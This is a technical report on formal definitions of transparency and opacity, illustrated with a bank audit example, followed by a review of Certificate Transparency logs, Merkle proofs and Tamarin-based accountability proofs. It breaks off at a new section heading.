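In $S_3$ the auditor learns of an error from a missing line, because the auditor expects one every day. (In one example, Bollig says that none of the four systems reveals an error immediately, but the reasoning there covers only errors that look like ordinary lines.) Bollig also describes observers who notice only steps with something to see and cannot count the others. An auditor of this kind would not notice the missing line, so errors in $S_3$ can go undetected. The auditor's view therefore has to include either a schedule of when lines are due or consecutive numbers on the lines.

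$S_4$ satisfies the diagnosability formula, but for any number $D$ there is a run in which the auditor still does not know that the error occurred $D$ steps after it happened. $S_4$ satisfies the formula only because the definition of $S_4$ excludes runs in which the review never ends. Bollig represents systems as Büchi automata, finite-state machines that accept an infinite run only if it visits certain states infinitely often. This condition can exclude endless stalling without limiting how long a finite stall lasts. If every infinite run of a finite-state machine is allowed, eventual detection implies a fixed maximum delay. If the bank is the adversary, we should not assume that it will eventually stop stalling. Without that assumption, $S_4$ includes all the undetectable runs of $S_2$.

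### Adding a deadline

The remedy is to write the delay into the formula:

$$\mathsf{G}(e \to \mathsf{X}^D\,\mathsf{K}_a\,\mathsf{P}\,e),$$

where $\mathsf{X}^D$ means "$D$ steps later". $S_1$ satisfies this with $D=2$ and $S_3$ with $D=0$, while $S_2$ and $S_4$ do not satisfy it for any $D$. The formula names an observer, a fact and a time, so it can serve as the formal core of transparency.

Bollig proves that a system meets the deadline if and only if there is an alarm, computed as a function of the observer's view, that goes off no later than $D$ steps after every error and never goes off in a run without an error. To "know" therefore means only to have such an alarm.

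Transparency requires the auditor to learn whether the bank used an unregistered model, but the formula covers only the case in which it did. Bollig shows that the other case follows for a single observer. If no error has occurred so far, the observer knows that none had occurred up to $D$ steps ago. Suppose an honest run looked the same to the auditor as a run with an error at least $D$ steps ago. In the run with the error, the auditor would by now know about it. Knowledge depends only on what the auditor has seen, so the auditor would also know of an error in the honest run. That is impossible, because only true statements can be known. The second case fails in $S_4$, where after ten years of ordinary lines the auditor still does not know that the bank was honest even in the first year.

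The equivalence also fails when several observers do not share what they see. Suppose every unregistered use triggers a notice to either the financial regulator or the data protection authority. At least one of them then learns of each use, but neither can conclude from receiving no notice that no unregistered use occurred, because the notice may have gone to the other. If they pooled their notices, they would count as one observer and the equivalence would hold again.

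The formula does not adequately cover repeated offences. Once the auditor knows that the bank has used an unregistered model, $\mathsf{K}_a\mathsf{P}e$ stays true forever, so every later use meets the deadline automatically, and the bank could hide those uses without violating the requirement. To cover every declined application, the requirement needs a separate fact $e_i$ for each application $i$, stating that an unregistered version scored it, and the formula must hold for every $i$.

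With a deadline, two finite runs are enough to refute transparency. Bollig proves that the formula fails exactly when the system has two runs $t$ and $t'$ and a step $k$ such that $t$ contains an error at step $k$, $t'$ contains no error up to step $k+D$, and both look the same to the observer up to step $k+D$. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of property 2-safety. The auditor cannot identify such a pair from the daily lines alone, because the two runs look identical there. Someone else, such as a whistleblower or a tester with access to the bank's servers, would have to see $e$ itself.

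Inspections can set a deadline when the daily lines do not. *Opacity with Orwellian Observers and Intransitive Non-interference* (Mullins and Yeddes, 2013) studies observers who learn everything previously hidden when a "downgrading" event occurs. Its intended application is declassification, but an inspection that opens the bank's sealed records works the same way. If inspections happen at least every ninety days and the sealed records are accurate, even $S_2$ becomes transparent with a delay of ninety steps.

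### Removing behaviour

Transparency and opacity are both hyperproperties, so refinement, the narrowing of a specification into a program, might invalidate either. The arguments below about refinement and combining components are this report's derivations from Bollig's definitions, not theorems from his notes.

Transparency with a deadline survives refinement if the observer's view stays the same. Let $T' \subseteq T$ be the traces that remain after refinement. If the refined system violated the formula, $T'$ would contain a violating pair of traces. Both traces would also belong to $T$, so the original system would already have violated the formula. Transparency without a deadline also survives, because removing traces leaves fewer alternatives for the observer to rule out. A regulator who has checked this property on the specification of a lending system therefore does not have to check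 it again for every program that does only what the specification allows.

The condition about the observer's view is easy to violate. If a programmer merges daily lines into a monthly summary to save storage, this changes what the auditor sees as well as what the system does, so the argument no longer applies.

The same step can destroy opacity. Suppose the bank may or may not run a fraud investigation on a new customer, and its replies to the customer look the same either way. An attacker who sees only the replies cannot tell whether an investigation has taken place. If the bank then decides to investigate every new customer on the first day, it has only removed behaviours, namely the runs without an investigation. But the attacker was uncertain because those runs were possible, and anyone who knows the new rule now knows that each new customer has been under investigation.

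Yin describes a controller, called a supervisor, that restricts a system to keep a secret safe. He explains that if the intruder does not know how the supervisor works, an innocent run of the unrestricted system can still provide cover, even if the supervisor would prevent it. If the intruder does know, the innocent run must also be possible in the restricted system. By contrast, an auditor who is unaware of a restriction can still catch every error on time with the monitor for the original system, although a monitor for the restricted system might catch some errors sooner.

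### Combining components

Combining components can break transparency even if each component is transparent on its own. Let the bank's scoring service be $S_1$, and add a debt collection service whose possible runs are $\{p\}^\omega + \{p\}^*\{r\}^\omega$. This service never uses a scoring model, but at some point it may begin a routine reconciliation of accounts, whose notices use the same code, $r$. Each day the auditor receives one line that lists the codes from both services without identifying which service sent each code.

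Suppose the scoring service uses an unregistered model on day 10 while the collection service works as usual. From day 12, the line shows $r$ from scoring and $p$ from collection. Now suppose instead that scoring uses only registered models and collection starts its reconciliation on day 12. From then on, the line shows $p$ from scoring and $r$ from collection. In both cases, the auditor sees $\{p\}$ through day 11 and $\{p,r\}$ from day 12 onwards, so no deadline would be long enough for the auditor to tell the two runs apart.

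Labelling each code with the service that sent it restores the property. If scoring uses codes $p_1, r_1$ and collection uses $p_2, r_2$, two combined runs that look the same to the auditor must also look the same in their scoring parts. A violating pair in the combined system would therefore contain a violating pair in the scoring service $S_1$, which has none for $D=2$.

The argument holds only if connecting the services does not let the scoring service do anything it could not do alone, and the collection service cannot write under the scoring service's label. If the services run at different speeds, each needs its own step count, because otherwise a slow service could look like one with a missing line.

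### What checking costs

Bollig states that engineers with a finite-state model can check a deadline in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and with $D$. He leaves the proof as an exercise, but one method follows from the pair of runs. Engineers run two copies of the model side by side, allowing only combinations of steps that look the same to the observer and no errors in the second copy. They start counting steps when an error occurs in the first copy. If the count can reach $D$ and both copies can still continue as legitimate runs, the model violates the deadline. For a model with $n$ states, there are at most $n^2(D+2)$ combinations to examine. With a thousand states and a deadline of thirty steps, that is 32 million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

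Opacity is harder to verify because a pair of runs cannot refute it. In Yin's general form, opacity requires that for every secret run there is a non-secret run that looks the same. Refuting this requires a secret run and proof that every run that looks like it is also secret. The standard method tracks the set of all states the system could be in after each observation, and $n$ states have $2^n$ subsets, which is more than $10^{300}$ for a thousand states.

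Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this difficulty entirely. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) examines six notions of opacity, which differ in whether the secret concerns, for example, the present state, the starting state or any past state. If the intruder can see at least two kinds of event, checking any of the six is PSPACE-complete. The check can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the model, but it is as hard as any other problem with that limit, and the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Balun and Masopust also cite a result that verifying that an $n$-state system will never reveal a past visit to a secret state may require ruling out discovery up to $2^n-2$ steps later.

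These are worst cases, and Yin notes that researchers know much less about how much computation typical applications require. But even the less demanding check can be infeasible for a large system. Five components with a thousand states each can have $10^{15}$ combined states and $10^{30}$ pairs of combined states. Labels that identify the sender therefore also help by letting engineers check the scoring service alone. Yin reports that opacity is in general even harder to check in systems built from modules, although assumptions about how the secrets divide between modules can help.

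Continuous time makes opacity harder to verify. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide opacity for all systems with real-valued clocks, even when the observer sees the exact time of every event. A missed deadline still appears as a pair of runs in such systems. A requirement in whole days, such as the bank's thirty-day limit, can still be expressed in a finite-state model if the rest of the system can.

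### How much each party learns

Knowledge in this sense requires certainty, so a system still counts as opaque if an intruder is 99 per cent sure of the secret. Yin describes two probabilistic versions of opacity. One limits the probability that the system reveals the secret with certainty. The stricter one requires the probability of the secret to stay below a threshold whatever the intruder observes. The stricter version is often undecidable, because a checker would have to consider infinitely many probability distributions over the states.

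Both versions limit what an attacker learns. The auditor needs the reverse, and the following version is a construction made here. Let $E$ be 1 if an unregistered model scored a given application and 0 otherwise, and let $O_{\mathrm{aud}}$ be everything the auditor has seen by the deadline. Let $X$ be another customer's income and $O_{\mathrm{att}}$ everything the attacker has seen. A first attempt sets a lower bound for the auditor beside an upper bound for the attacker:

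$$I(E; O_{\mathrm{aud}}) \ge H(E) - \varepsilon, \qquad I(X; O_{\mathrm{att}}) \le \delta.$$

$H(E)$ is the uncertainty about $E$ in bits before any observations, and $I$ is the number of bits that the observations remove on average. For example, suppose that an unregistered model scores one application in ten, and the system reports 95 per cent of these cases with no false alarms. The auditor's initial uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and the reports remove about 0.42 bits of it on average.

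For rare events the auditor's bound is nearly worthless. If an unregistered model scores only one application in a thousand, the initial uncertainty is about 0.011 bits. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a bank that showed the auditor nothing at all would comply. A better requirement limits the probability of a miss among the cases that matter:

$$\Pr(\text{the auditor does not know by the deadline} \mid E = 1) \le \varepsilon.$$

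The randomness behind this probability must come from something the bank does not control. A log that catches 95 per cent of unregistered uses on average offers little protection if the bank can work out which 5 per cent it misses. Suppose instead that the auditor secretly and independently selects each file with a probability of 5 per cent, and that opening a file always shows which version scored it. A bank that has used an unregistered model on sixty applications then escapes detection with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6 per cent, whichever sixty it chose.

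### Dependence on the model

All these guarantees assume that the actual run is in $T$, the set of runs that the model allows. If the real system can do something that the model excludes, the observer can "know" something false.

For example, a proof that $S_1$ is transparent does not protect the auditor if bank staff can switch off the mismatch notices. The bank could then use an unregistered model while the auditor receives ordinary lines forever. From those lines, a monitor based on $S_1$ would report that the bank was certainly honest up to two days ago, which would leave the auditor worse off than with no monitor. A monitor can sometimes detect that $S_1$ is wrong. If an ordinary line follows a mismatch notice, which $S_1$ does not allow, the monitor's list of possible states becomes empty. But it cannot detect a departure from $S_1$ that looks like a run $S_1$ allows.

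Research on opacity usually assumes that the observer has a correct model of the system. Balun and Masopust assume an intruder who knows the system's structure completely and is limited only in what he can observe. This assumption is cautious when the aim is to keep a secret, because a less informed intruder will normally deduce less, but it is risky for transparency, where the guarantee depends on what the auditor can deduce. Yin points out that for large systems a model may be missing, inaccurate or take too many resources to build.

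If transparency is proved for a model that allows more behaviour than the real system, the guarantee also holds for the real system, as long as the auditor's view is the same, because removing behaviour preserves transparency. An engineer who is unsure whether staff can switch off the notices should therefore include that possibility in the model and check whether the proof still holds. A proof of opacity for such a model may not carry over to the real system, because it may rely on innocent runs that never happen in reality.

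This caution has a limit, because if the model allows every possible sequence of events, every observation fits some run without an error, and the auditor never learns of a hidden one. Any guarantee about hidden facts therefore has to exclude some runs, and where no reliable model exists, experiments have to justify the exclusion. For the bank, the guarantee has to exclude runs in which the bank uses an unregistered model and the auditor's view stays ordinary past the deadline. Because the bank is the adversary, the justification has to come from evidence that it cannot forge or withhold without being noticed, not from its own assurance. Public logs can provide such evidence, and researchers have defined transparency for them in the language of the Tamarin verification program.

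## Public logs and the formal verification of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to recognise genuine sites. Like the bank in the lending example, the organisations that issue certificates keep records that outsiders depend on, and may themselves be at fault. All major browsers support the system, and cryptographers have proved guarantees for it under several definitions, most recently using the Tamarin program.

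### False certificates

A website's encryption key protects visitors only if the browser can verify that the key belongs to the site. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who controls the site and signs a certificate that ties the site's name to the key. Browsers trust root authorities directly, and these can certify intermediate authorities, which also sign certificates. There are hundreds of root authorities, and any of them can certify a false key for any site. Whoever holds the matching secret key can then pose as the site and read what visitors send.

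*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes how an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com in July 2011 from DigiNotar, a prominent Dutch certificate authority. The intruder may have used it for weeks before 28 August, when large-scale attacks on users' connections in Iran came to light. With hundreds of authorities issuing certificates, a site's owner could hardly notice a false one.

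*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that certificate authorities enter their certificates in public logs and that browsers eventually refuse any certificate without evidence of logging. An authority could still sign a false certificate, but browsers would accept it only if the authority had also submitted it to a log, where the site's owner could look for it. Laurie and colleagues, who worked at Google, did not want people to have to trust the log operators either, so they chose a data structure that outsiders can check.

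### Proofs from a hash tree

The logs use SHA-256, a hash function that turns data of any length into a 32-byte value. Cryptographers assume that it is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value. A Merkle tree uses a hash function to give a whole list a single fingerprint. Let $H$ be the function, let $\|$ stand for joining data end to end, and let $d_0,\ldots,d_7$ be eight log entries. The log operator hashes each entry to get $h_i = H(0\,\|\,d_i)$, and then hashes neighbouring values in pairs until only one value, the root $r$, remains. On the right-hand side of the tree, this gives

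$$h_{45} = H(1\,\|\,h_4\,\|\,h_5), \qquad h_{4567} = H(1\,\|\,h_{45}\,\|\,h_{67}), \qquad r = H(1\,\|\,h_{0123}\,\|\,h_{4567}).$$

Suppose an auditor holds $r$ and wants to know whether the log contains $d_5$. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The auditor computes $h_5$ from the entry, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{45}$, combines that with $h_{67}$ to get $h_{4567}$, and combines that with $h_{0123}$. If the result equals $r$, the entry is in the log. The three hashes total 96 bytes, and the auditor does not need to see any of the other seven entries.

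Doubling the number of entries in a log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the inclusion proof. A billion is between $2^{29}$ and $2^{30}$, so an inclusion proof for a log with a billion entries needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

To forge an inclusion proof, an operator would have to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Suppose a proof leads from an entry that is not in the list to the correct root. The auditor's calculation and the real tree then agree at the root but disagree at the bottom, so there must be a collision somewhere in between. Dowling and colleagues turn this argument into a formal proof. The 0 and 1 at the start of the inputs prevent an operator from passing off an inner part of the tree as an entry.

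An append-only proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with all the entries of an older version, unchanged. Suppose the auditor saw the root when the log had six entries, $r_6 = H(1\,\|\,h_{0123}\,\|\,h_{45})$, and now sees $r$. The operator sends $h_{0123}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. Both calculations use the same $h_{0123}$ and $h_{45}$, so the first six entries have not changed. For a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

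Neither kind of proof helps a site owner find a certificate that she does not know about. Hicks points out that looking up particular certificates in such a tree takes work proportional to the length of the log, because new entries go at the end. CONIKS, a system for checking the encryption keys of messaging users, sorts its entries alphabetically instead, which makes lookups fast but requires long proofs to show that nothing has disappeared. Certificate Transparency relies on monitors, which download every new entry and look for certificates that should not be there. Site owners can run their own monitor or hire one.

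### A signed promise with a deadline

Log operators add new entries to the tree in batches, but authorities do not want to wait for the next batch before issuing a certificate. The operator therefore answers each submission immediately with a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours. The authority usually embeds this promise in the finished certificate, so a browser can check the operator's signature without contacting the log.

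A certificate authority first submits a preliminary version of the certificate to the log, in a form that browsers cannot accept. Laurie and colleagues treat signing a false preliminary version as equal to signing a false certificate, so an authority cannot excuse it as a draft. The log operator must also store the whole chain of certificates up to a root authority, because an authority could otherwise avoid blame by logging an incomplete chain.

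The merge delay works like the bank's thirty-day limit. If a log promises to include an entry and a root issued after the delay does not include it, the promise and the root together prove a breach.

Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log certificates, because browsers reject unlogged ones and customers have no use for a rejected certificate. The bank in the lending system has no such incentive, because a declined applicant gains nothing by refusing to accept an unlogged decision. A regulator could instead require the bank to send its decision records to an independent log operator and to include the operator's signed promise to log the record in every decision letter. Applicants could then complain at once if the promise was missing, and otherwise would hold evidence that the bank could not take back.

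### Omission and equivocation

A dishonest log operator can hide an entry by omission or by equivocation. Omission means leaving out an entry that the operator promised to include by a deadline. Anyone who holds the promise can expose the omission by asking for an inclusion proof after the deadline, but a monitor that sees only the log cannot detect it.

A log operator might equivocate by showing a victim's browser a version of the log that contains a false certificate and showing the site's owner a version without it. Each party can verify that its own version only grows, and neither will notice anything wrong until they compare root hashes.

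This comparison is simplest when both parties hold a root for the same number of entries. Let $\mathrm{valid}(k,n,r)$ mean that there is a valid signature, under the log's key $k$, on the statement that $r$ is the root of the first $n$ entries. An honest operator's signatures satisfy

$$\forall n, r_1, r_2:\quad \mathrm{valid}(k,n,r_1) \wedge \mathrm{valid}(k,n,r_2) \Rightarrow r_1 = r_2.$$

Unlike the formula from Tudorache and colleagues, this one lets the operator sign an updated log every day, because it only requires roots for the same number of entries to agree. Two signed roots that violate this condition prove equivocation to anyone. If the parties hold roots for different numbers of entries, they can ask the operator for an append-only proof, which it cannot supply if it has equivocated. A monitor that has kept the full list of entries can also compute what the earlier root should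 have been.

### Guarantees for the log itself

*Transparency Overlays and Applications* (Chase and Meiklejohn, 2016) separates Certificate Transparency's logging mechanism from its use for certificates. Its "transparency overlay" adds a log server, auditors and monitors to any system that produces events. An auditor keeps only a short snapshot of the log and checks whether particular events are in it. A monitor needs storage comparable to the whole log and searches it for bad events. Auditors and monitors also compare their views of the log, a step known as gossip.

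Chase and Meiklejohn prove three guarantees and define each by what an adversary would have to do to break it:

| Guarantee | The adversary breaks it if |
|---|---|
| Consistency | An auditor thinks an event is in the log, a monitor thinks it is not, and their comparison yields no valid evidence of the inconsistency |
| Non-frameability | Someone produces valid evidence of misbehaviour against an honest log operator |
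| Accountability | The operator promised to include an event, the auditor and the monitor believe it is missing, and they have no valid evidence against the operator |

Accountability in this table covers only promises the operator breaks. It also depends on the auditor listing the events that fail the inclusion check and reporting them to the monitor. Non-frameability requires, among other things, that nobody else can forge the operator's signature.

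Together, the guarantees support an argument that bad events will be detected. The system obtains a promise for every event, and auditors check that the promised events are in the log. Consistency and accountability ensure that the monitor's version of the log also contains those events, unless there is evidence against the operator. The monitor inspects its version and finds the bad events. Some party must carry out each step, and Chase and Meiklejohn list as an open question whether all these parties are necessary.

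Chase and Meiklejohn's overlay construction needs only a signature scheme and a way of committing to a growing list. The simplest such commitment is a chain in which each new hash covers the latest event and the previous hash. Proving that an early event is in the chain requires every later event, whereas a Merkle tree needs only a few hashes. Chase and Meiklejohn also apply the overlay to Bitcoin, where it lets users store one small value instead of the entire record of transactions. Logs of released software can use the same kinds of proof.

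Dowling and colleagues analyse the algorithms of Certificate Transparency. They show that, if the hash function is collision resistant, a dishonest operator cannot feasibly produce two different lists with the same root, or an inclusion proof for an entry that is absent from the list behind the root. Nor can the operator produce an append-only proof when the older list is not the beginning of the newer one. If signatures are also unforgeable, a dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for omitting an entry. These results concern the entries behind a given root, so an operator could still sign two different roots for two audiences. The analysis also leaves out threats in which a party fails to act.

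### Blaming exactly the responsible parties

Evidence against a log operator may not identify the authority that signed a false certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) therefore uses a broader definition of accountability, which Kevin Morio and Robert Künnemann published in 2021. The definition applies to any protocol and any property $\varphi$ the protocol is meant to secure.

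The definition uses tests, which are conditions on the evidence that the parties hold. Each test that succeeds names one or more parties as responsible. Let $V(t)$ be the verdict on a run $t$, the collection of all groups that the tests name. Let $C_\varphi(t)$ be the collection of all minimal groups of parties whose deviation from the protocol jointly caused a violation of $\varphi$ in that run. The protocol provides accountability for $\varphi$ if

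$$V(t) = C_\varphi(t) \quad \text{for every run } t.$$

For example, let $\varphi$ be the condition that a registered model scores every application. Suppose the supplier delivers an unregistered version and the bank knowingly installs it, and neither could have caused the violation alone. The correct verdict is a single group, $\{\{\text{supplier},\text{bank}\}\}$. If a loan officer separately runs another unregistered model the next day, the verdict must also contain the group $\{\text{officer}\}$. It would be wrong to name only the bank, or to add the innocent company that rents out the servers.

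Accountability implies verifiability, the property that a violation can be detected from the available evidence. If $\varphi$ holds, no group caused a violation, so $C_\varphi(t)$ is empty. If $\varphi$ fails, at least one group caused the failure. Since the verdict always equals $C_\varphi(t)$, we get

$$V(t) = \varnothing \iff t \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

An empty verdict means nothing went wrong. In 2010, Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt examined how accountability relates to verifiability. According to Treitz and Künnemann, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt specify who deserves blame through policies written for each protocol, while the 2021 definition relies on a general account of causation.

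Causation is hard to check automatically, so Morio and Künnemann break accountability into six simpler conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. One is verifiability. Another is that whenever a test succeeds, the adversary controls the parties it names, so honest parties are not blamed. Each test must also succeed in some run where only the named parties are corrupt, because otherwise they might be unable to cause the violation without help. No smaller part of a named group may be enough to make any test succeed, which keeps bystanders out of the verdict. The other two conditions are more technical.

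In an earlier analysis from 2024, Sara Wrótniak and colleagues proved by hand that Certificate Transparency provides accountability under their own, weaker definition. Treitz and Künnemann object that this definition guarantees at most that someone can identify some responsible party, and that it provides no way to blame several parties or anyone other than an authority. They nevertheless credit the earlier work with motivating their own and helping them formulate some of the tests.

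### The Tamarin model

Treitz and Künnemann model authorities, log operators, monitors, browsers and site owners in Tamarin. The attacker controls the network and can corrupt parties, but cannot break the cryptography. The number of participants is unlimited. An honest log operator maintains a single log, while a corrupt one can maintain any number and choose which one each party sees.

The model treats a Merkle proof as a token that passes the check exactly when the corresponding statement is true of the log that the operator presented. It does not calculate hashes, so the Tamarin analysis assumes that the proofs are reliable, and results like those of Dowling and colleagues have to justify that assumption. To represent the merge delay, the model divides time into periods and makes an entry visible only in a later period than the one in which the operator added it.

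The main security goal is authenticity, which means that whenever a browser accepts a certificate, the authority has already checked that its contents are true. Without logs, this fails if the authority that signed the certificate is corrupt, or if a root authority certifies a bogus intermediate authority. The tests identify the culprit using a public database in which root authorities must list the intermediate authorities they certify. If the intermediate authority is listed, it is held responsible. Otherwise, the root authority is. The model assumes that this database is honest.

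Treitz and Künnemann start by adding a trusted outsider who checks whether certificates are correct, for example by telephoning the site's owner and comparing keys. With this outsider, authenticity can still fail, but the tests always identify the authority at fault, a property they call accountable authenticity. Nobody can make such a call for every certificate, so the question is whether logs and monitors can replace the outsider.

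They define transparency separately. Suppose a browser accepts a certificate $c$ at time $t_1$, with promises from the logs $L_1$ and $L_2$. If anyone later checks either log for $c$, the check must succeed:

$$\mathrm{Accept}(c,L_1,L_2)@t_1 \wedge L \in \{L_1,L_2\} \wedge t_1 < t_2 \wedge \mathrm{Check}(L,c)@t_2 \Rightarrow \mathrm{Found}(L,c)@t_2.$$

The definition refers to what a checker finds because requiring only that the certificate be in the log would be too weak. An equivocating operator could put the certificate in a version of the log that nobody else sees. Accountable transparency is the weaker requirement that if a check fails, the tests identify whoever is responsible.

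This is a trace property, unlike the knowledge-based definition of transparency, which compares runs. It is also a safety property, because a failed check after acceptance is an identifiable bad event. It does not require anyone to check, but anyone who does gains knowledge. Suppose all log operators are honest, the merge delay is one day, and the owner of a site reads every log that browsers trust. If she finds no false certificate for her site, she knows that no browser accepted one more than a day ago.

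### Results for plain logs

Transparency fails if a log operator is dishonest, because the operator can withhold the entry from whoever asks for it. If both operators are honest, transparency holds only after the merge delay has passed, because the logs may not contain the entry before then. If only one of the two operators is honest, transparency holds for that operator's log.

Plain Certificate Transparency provides accountable authenticity only if both the monitor and the logs are honest. Tamarin found an attack that works when only the monitor is honest. A corrupt authority issues a false certificate, and a browser accepts it. When the monitor downloads the log that should contain the certificate, the log's corrupt operator supplies a version that omits it. The monitor finds nothing suspicious and returns an empty verdict, blaming neither the authority nor the operator. Authenticity has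 failed without any party being blamed, so the system lacks even verifiability in this case.

Current browser policies make this harder for an attacker to arrange. Browsers accept promises only from a pool of seven or eight log operators and require at least two promises from different operators. An attacker can choose which logs to use, so the attack requires two cooperating operators from the pool. Plain Certificate Transparency is therefore safe from this attack if at most one operator in the pool is dishonest.

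### Auditing promises and gossiping about roots

Google introduced an auditing scheme for Chrome users to catch operators who break their promises. If a user opts in, the browser uploads a random selection of the certificates it encounters, with the promises attached, to a monitor that Google runs. The monitor can then request inclusion proofs from the logs.

Treitz and Künnemann prove that with an honest monitor, auditing provides accountable authenticity even if authorities and log operators are corrupt. The monitor receives the certificate from a browser instead of depending on a log, so a log operator cannot protect the authority by hiding the entry. If the certificate's contents are false, the authority's signature is the evidence against the authority.

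Auditing provides accountable transparency but not transparency itself, since an operator can still omit an entry. The proof of accountable transparency assumes that the monitor gets a signed root from a browser that has already verified the certificate's inclusion under that root. Browsers do not currently perform this check, so this result is further from practice than the result about blaming authorities.

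In the version of gossip that Treitz and Künnemann model, browsers send the monitor only the signed roots they have received, without the certificates. The monitor fetches the latest version of the log and asks for an append-only proof between a browser's root and the latest one. If the operator has equivocated, the proof fails and the monitor correctly blames the operator. This provides accountable transparency as long as the browsers checked that their certificates were included under the roots they shared.

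However, gossip does not remove the need for honest logs when the aim is to hold authorities accountable. Suppose an operator shows a browser one version of the log and shows the monitor another version that lacks a certificate. The monitor learns that something is missing, but it has only the roots, not the certificate. It therefore cannot tell whether the certificate is false, in which case an authority is also guilty, or genuine, in which case authenticity was not violated.

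| Design | Who must be honest for the right authority to be blamed | Can an honest monitor identify a log operator that hides an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outsider who checks the certificates | Not applicable |
| Plain Certificate Transparency | Monitor and log operators | No |
| Auditing of promises | Monitor | Yes |
| Gossip about roots | Monitor and log operators | Yes |

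These results show that a promise can serve as evidence against a log operator, but blaming an authority requires the full certificate with the authority's signature. Similarly, if the bank's log contained only hashes of decision records, an auditor could prove that a record was missing but could not tell from the log alone who had used the wrong model.

Tamarin needed around five hours for all the automated proofs on a machine with 14 gigabytes of memory. Treitz and Künnemann intervened manually in six of the proofs, three of which concerned accountability. They also proved 192 minor statements, one for each rule in their models, to show that every rule can apply. Without such checks, a guarantee might hold only because the situation it covers can never arise.

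### The monitor and the correct certificate

The positive results for auditing still assume an honest monitor with information about which certificates are correct. A site's owner can supply this information because she knows which keys are hers. But the monitor must also act on the false certificates it receives. In one attack that Tamarin found, a dishonest monitor receives a false certificate and ignores it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor ignored the certificate or never received it.

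Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts could solve this problem in principle. The monitor would issue a receipt for every certificate it received, and browsers would refuse to proceed without one. If a false certificate was later discovered and the monitor had raised no alarm, the receipt would prove that the monitor had received the certificate. This provides accountable authenticity even if authorities, log operators and monitors are all corrupt.

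The site's owner now has to judge the certificate, and to do that she first needs the receipt. Sending it to her requires knowing which server is really hers, which is the problem certificates were supposed to solve. Treitz and Künnemann suggest that owners could instead pose as ordinary browsers and test the monitor at random. They present receipts as an illustration, not a worked-out proposal.

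The connection to the log also needs protection. If an attacker could intercept a monitor's request and replay an honest operator's old answer, recent entries would be missing and the monitor would wrongly blame the operator. The model assumes a secure channel, which rules out this attack. In practice, browser makers publish lists of trusted logs with their public keys, which monitors can use to verify who signed an answer. The model does not cover certificate revocation, which is usually the most urgent step after someone finds a false certificate.

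### What browsers check

Treitz and Künnemann examined Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave. They report that none requests inclusion proofs, although they found no information on this for Edge and Brave. The browsers check the signatures on log operators' promises to include certificates but leave it to others to find out whether the operators kept them, though Chrome alone is known to audit promises.

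Speed and privacy concerns discourage browsers from asking log operators about certificates. Each request reveals which site the user is visiting, and over time these requests would give the operator a browsing history. Chrome's auditing reveals part of this history to Google instead. Gossip appears more private because a root does not identify a site, but it works only if browsers also request inclusion proofs, and those requests do reveal the site. The main proposal for gossip, an internet draft, expired without browsers adopting it.

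Random auditing limits both the exposure and the protection. If browsers audit each certificate with probability $p$, and an attacker sends false certificates to $n$ participating browsers, the probability of detection is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, for example, an attack on 500 such browsers has a 99.3 per cent chance of detection, while an attack on a single person has a 1 per cent chance. Auditing poses no risk to an attacker who can single out people who have not opted in or whose browser does not audit. It therefore deters mass interception much more than it deters an attack on one dissident or journalist.

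Auditing also concentrates trust. A monitor for all participating browsers has to handle a heavy load quickly, and Chrome uploads only to Google's monitor. Treitz and Künnemann add that Google effectively decides which logs count for other browsers too. Sites choose their certificates before they know which browser a visitor will use, so they have little reason to include logs that are missing from Chrome's list, which contains Google's own logs.

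IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes that each certificate authority keep a log of everything it issues. Each certificate would contain its own inclusion proof, along with signatures from other parties that verify the log's operation. A browser could then check inclusion without asking anyone, so it would not have to reveal which site it is visiting. It would still have to rely on those other parties not to sign two conflicting versions of the log. A later version from July, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), is still a work in progress.

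### Symantec and Fina

Certificate Transparency has exposed certificates that should not have been issued. Dowling and colleagues report that on 14 September 2015, Thawte, a Symantec authority, issued certificates for two Google subdomains that Google had not requested. Google employees detected them through the logs by 17 September, and their immediate revocation limited the exposure to three days, whereas the false DigiNotar certificate may have been in use for weeks. Treitz and Künnemann cite the wider case against Symantec, in which the logs revealed multiple false certificates, as a success for the system. The logs provided the evidence, but Google imposed the penalty through its power as a browser maker to exclude an authority, publishing a plan in 2017 for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

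A certificate authority called Fina issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, although Cloudflare had not asked for them. The certificates were in public logs, but they went unnoticed for a long time before they were disclosed in September 2025.

The Fina case is compatible with the formal results. Transparency, as Treitz and Künnemann define it, requires that anyone who checks for a certificate will find it, and their accountability theorems cover only certificates that a monitor has checked. A log entry that nobody checks against the facts is therefore consistent with both the definition and the theorems. The two cases differed in that Google's staff noticed entries that did not belong in the logs, while for a long time nobody noticed the ones for 1.1.1.1.

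For the bank, a public log would therefore need an auditor with a duty to read it by a fixed date. Site owners such as Google and Cloudflare can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they requested, but the bank's auditor could not tell from an entry whether the registered model had scored an application. The log can prove that the bank has not changed the entry since writing it, even if the entry was false from the start.

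## Proving that the disclosed program is the one that ran

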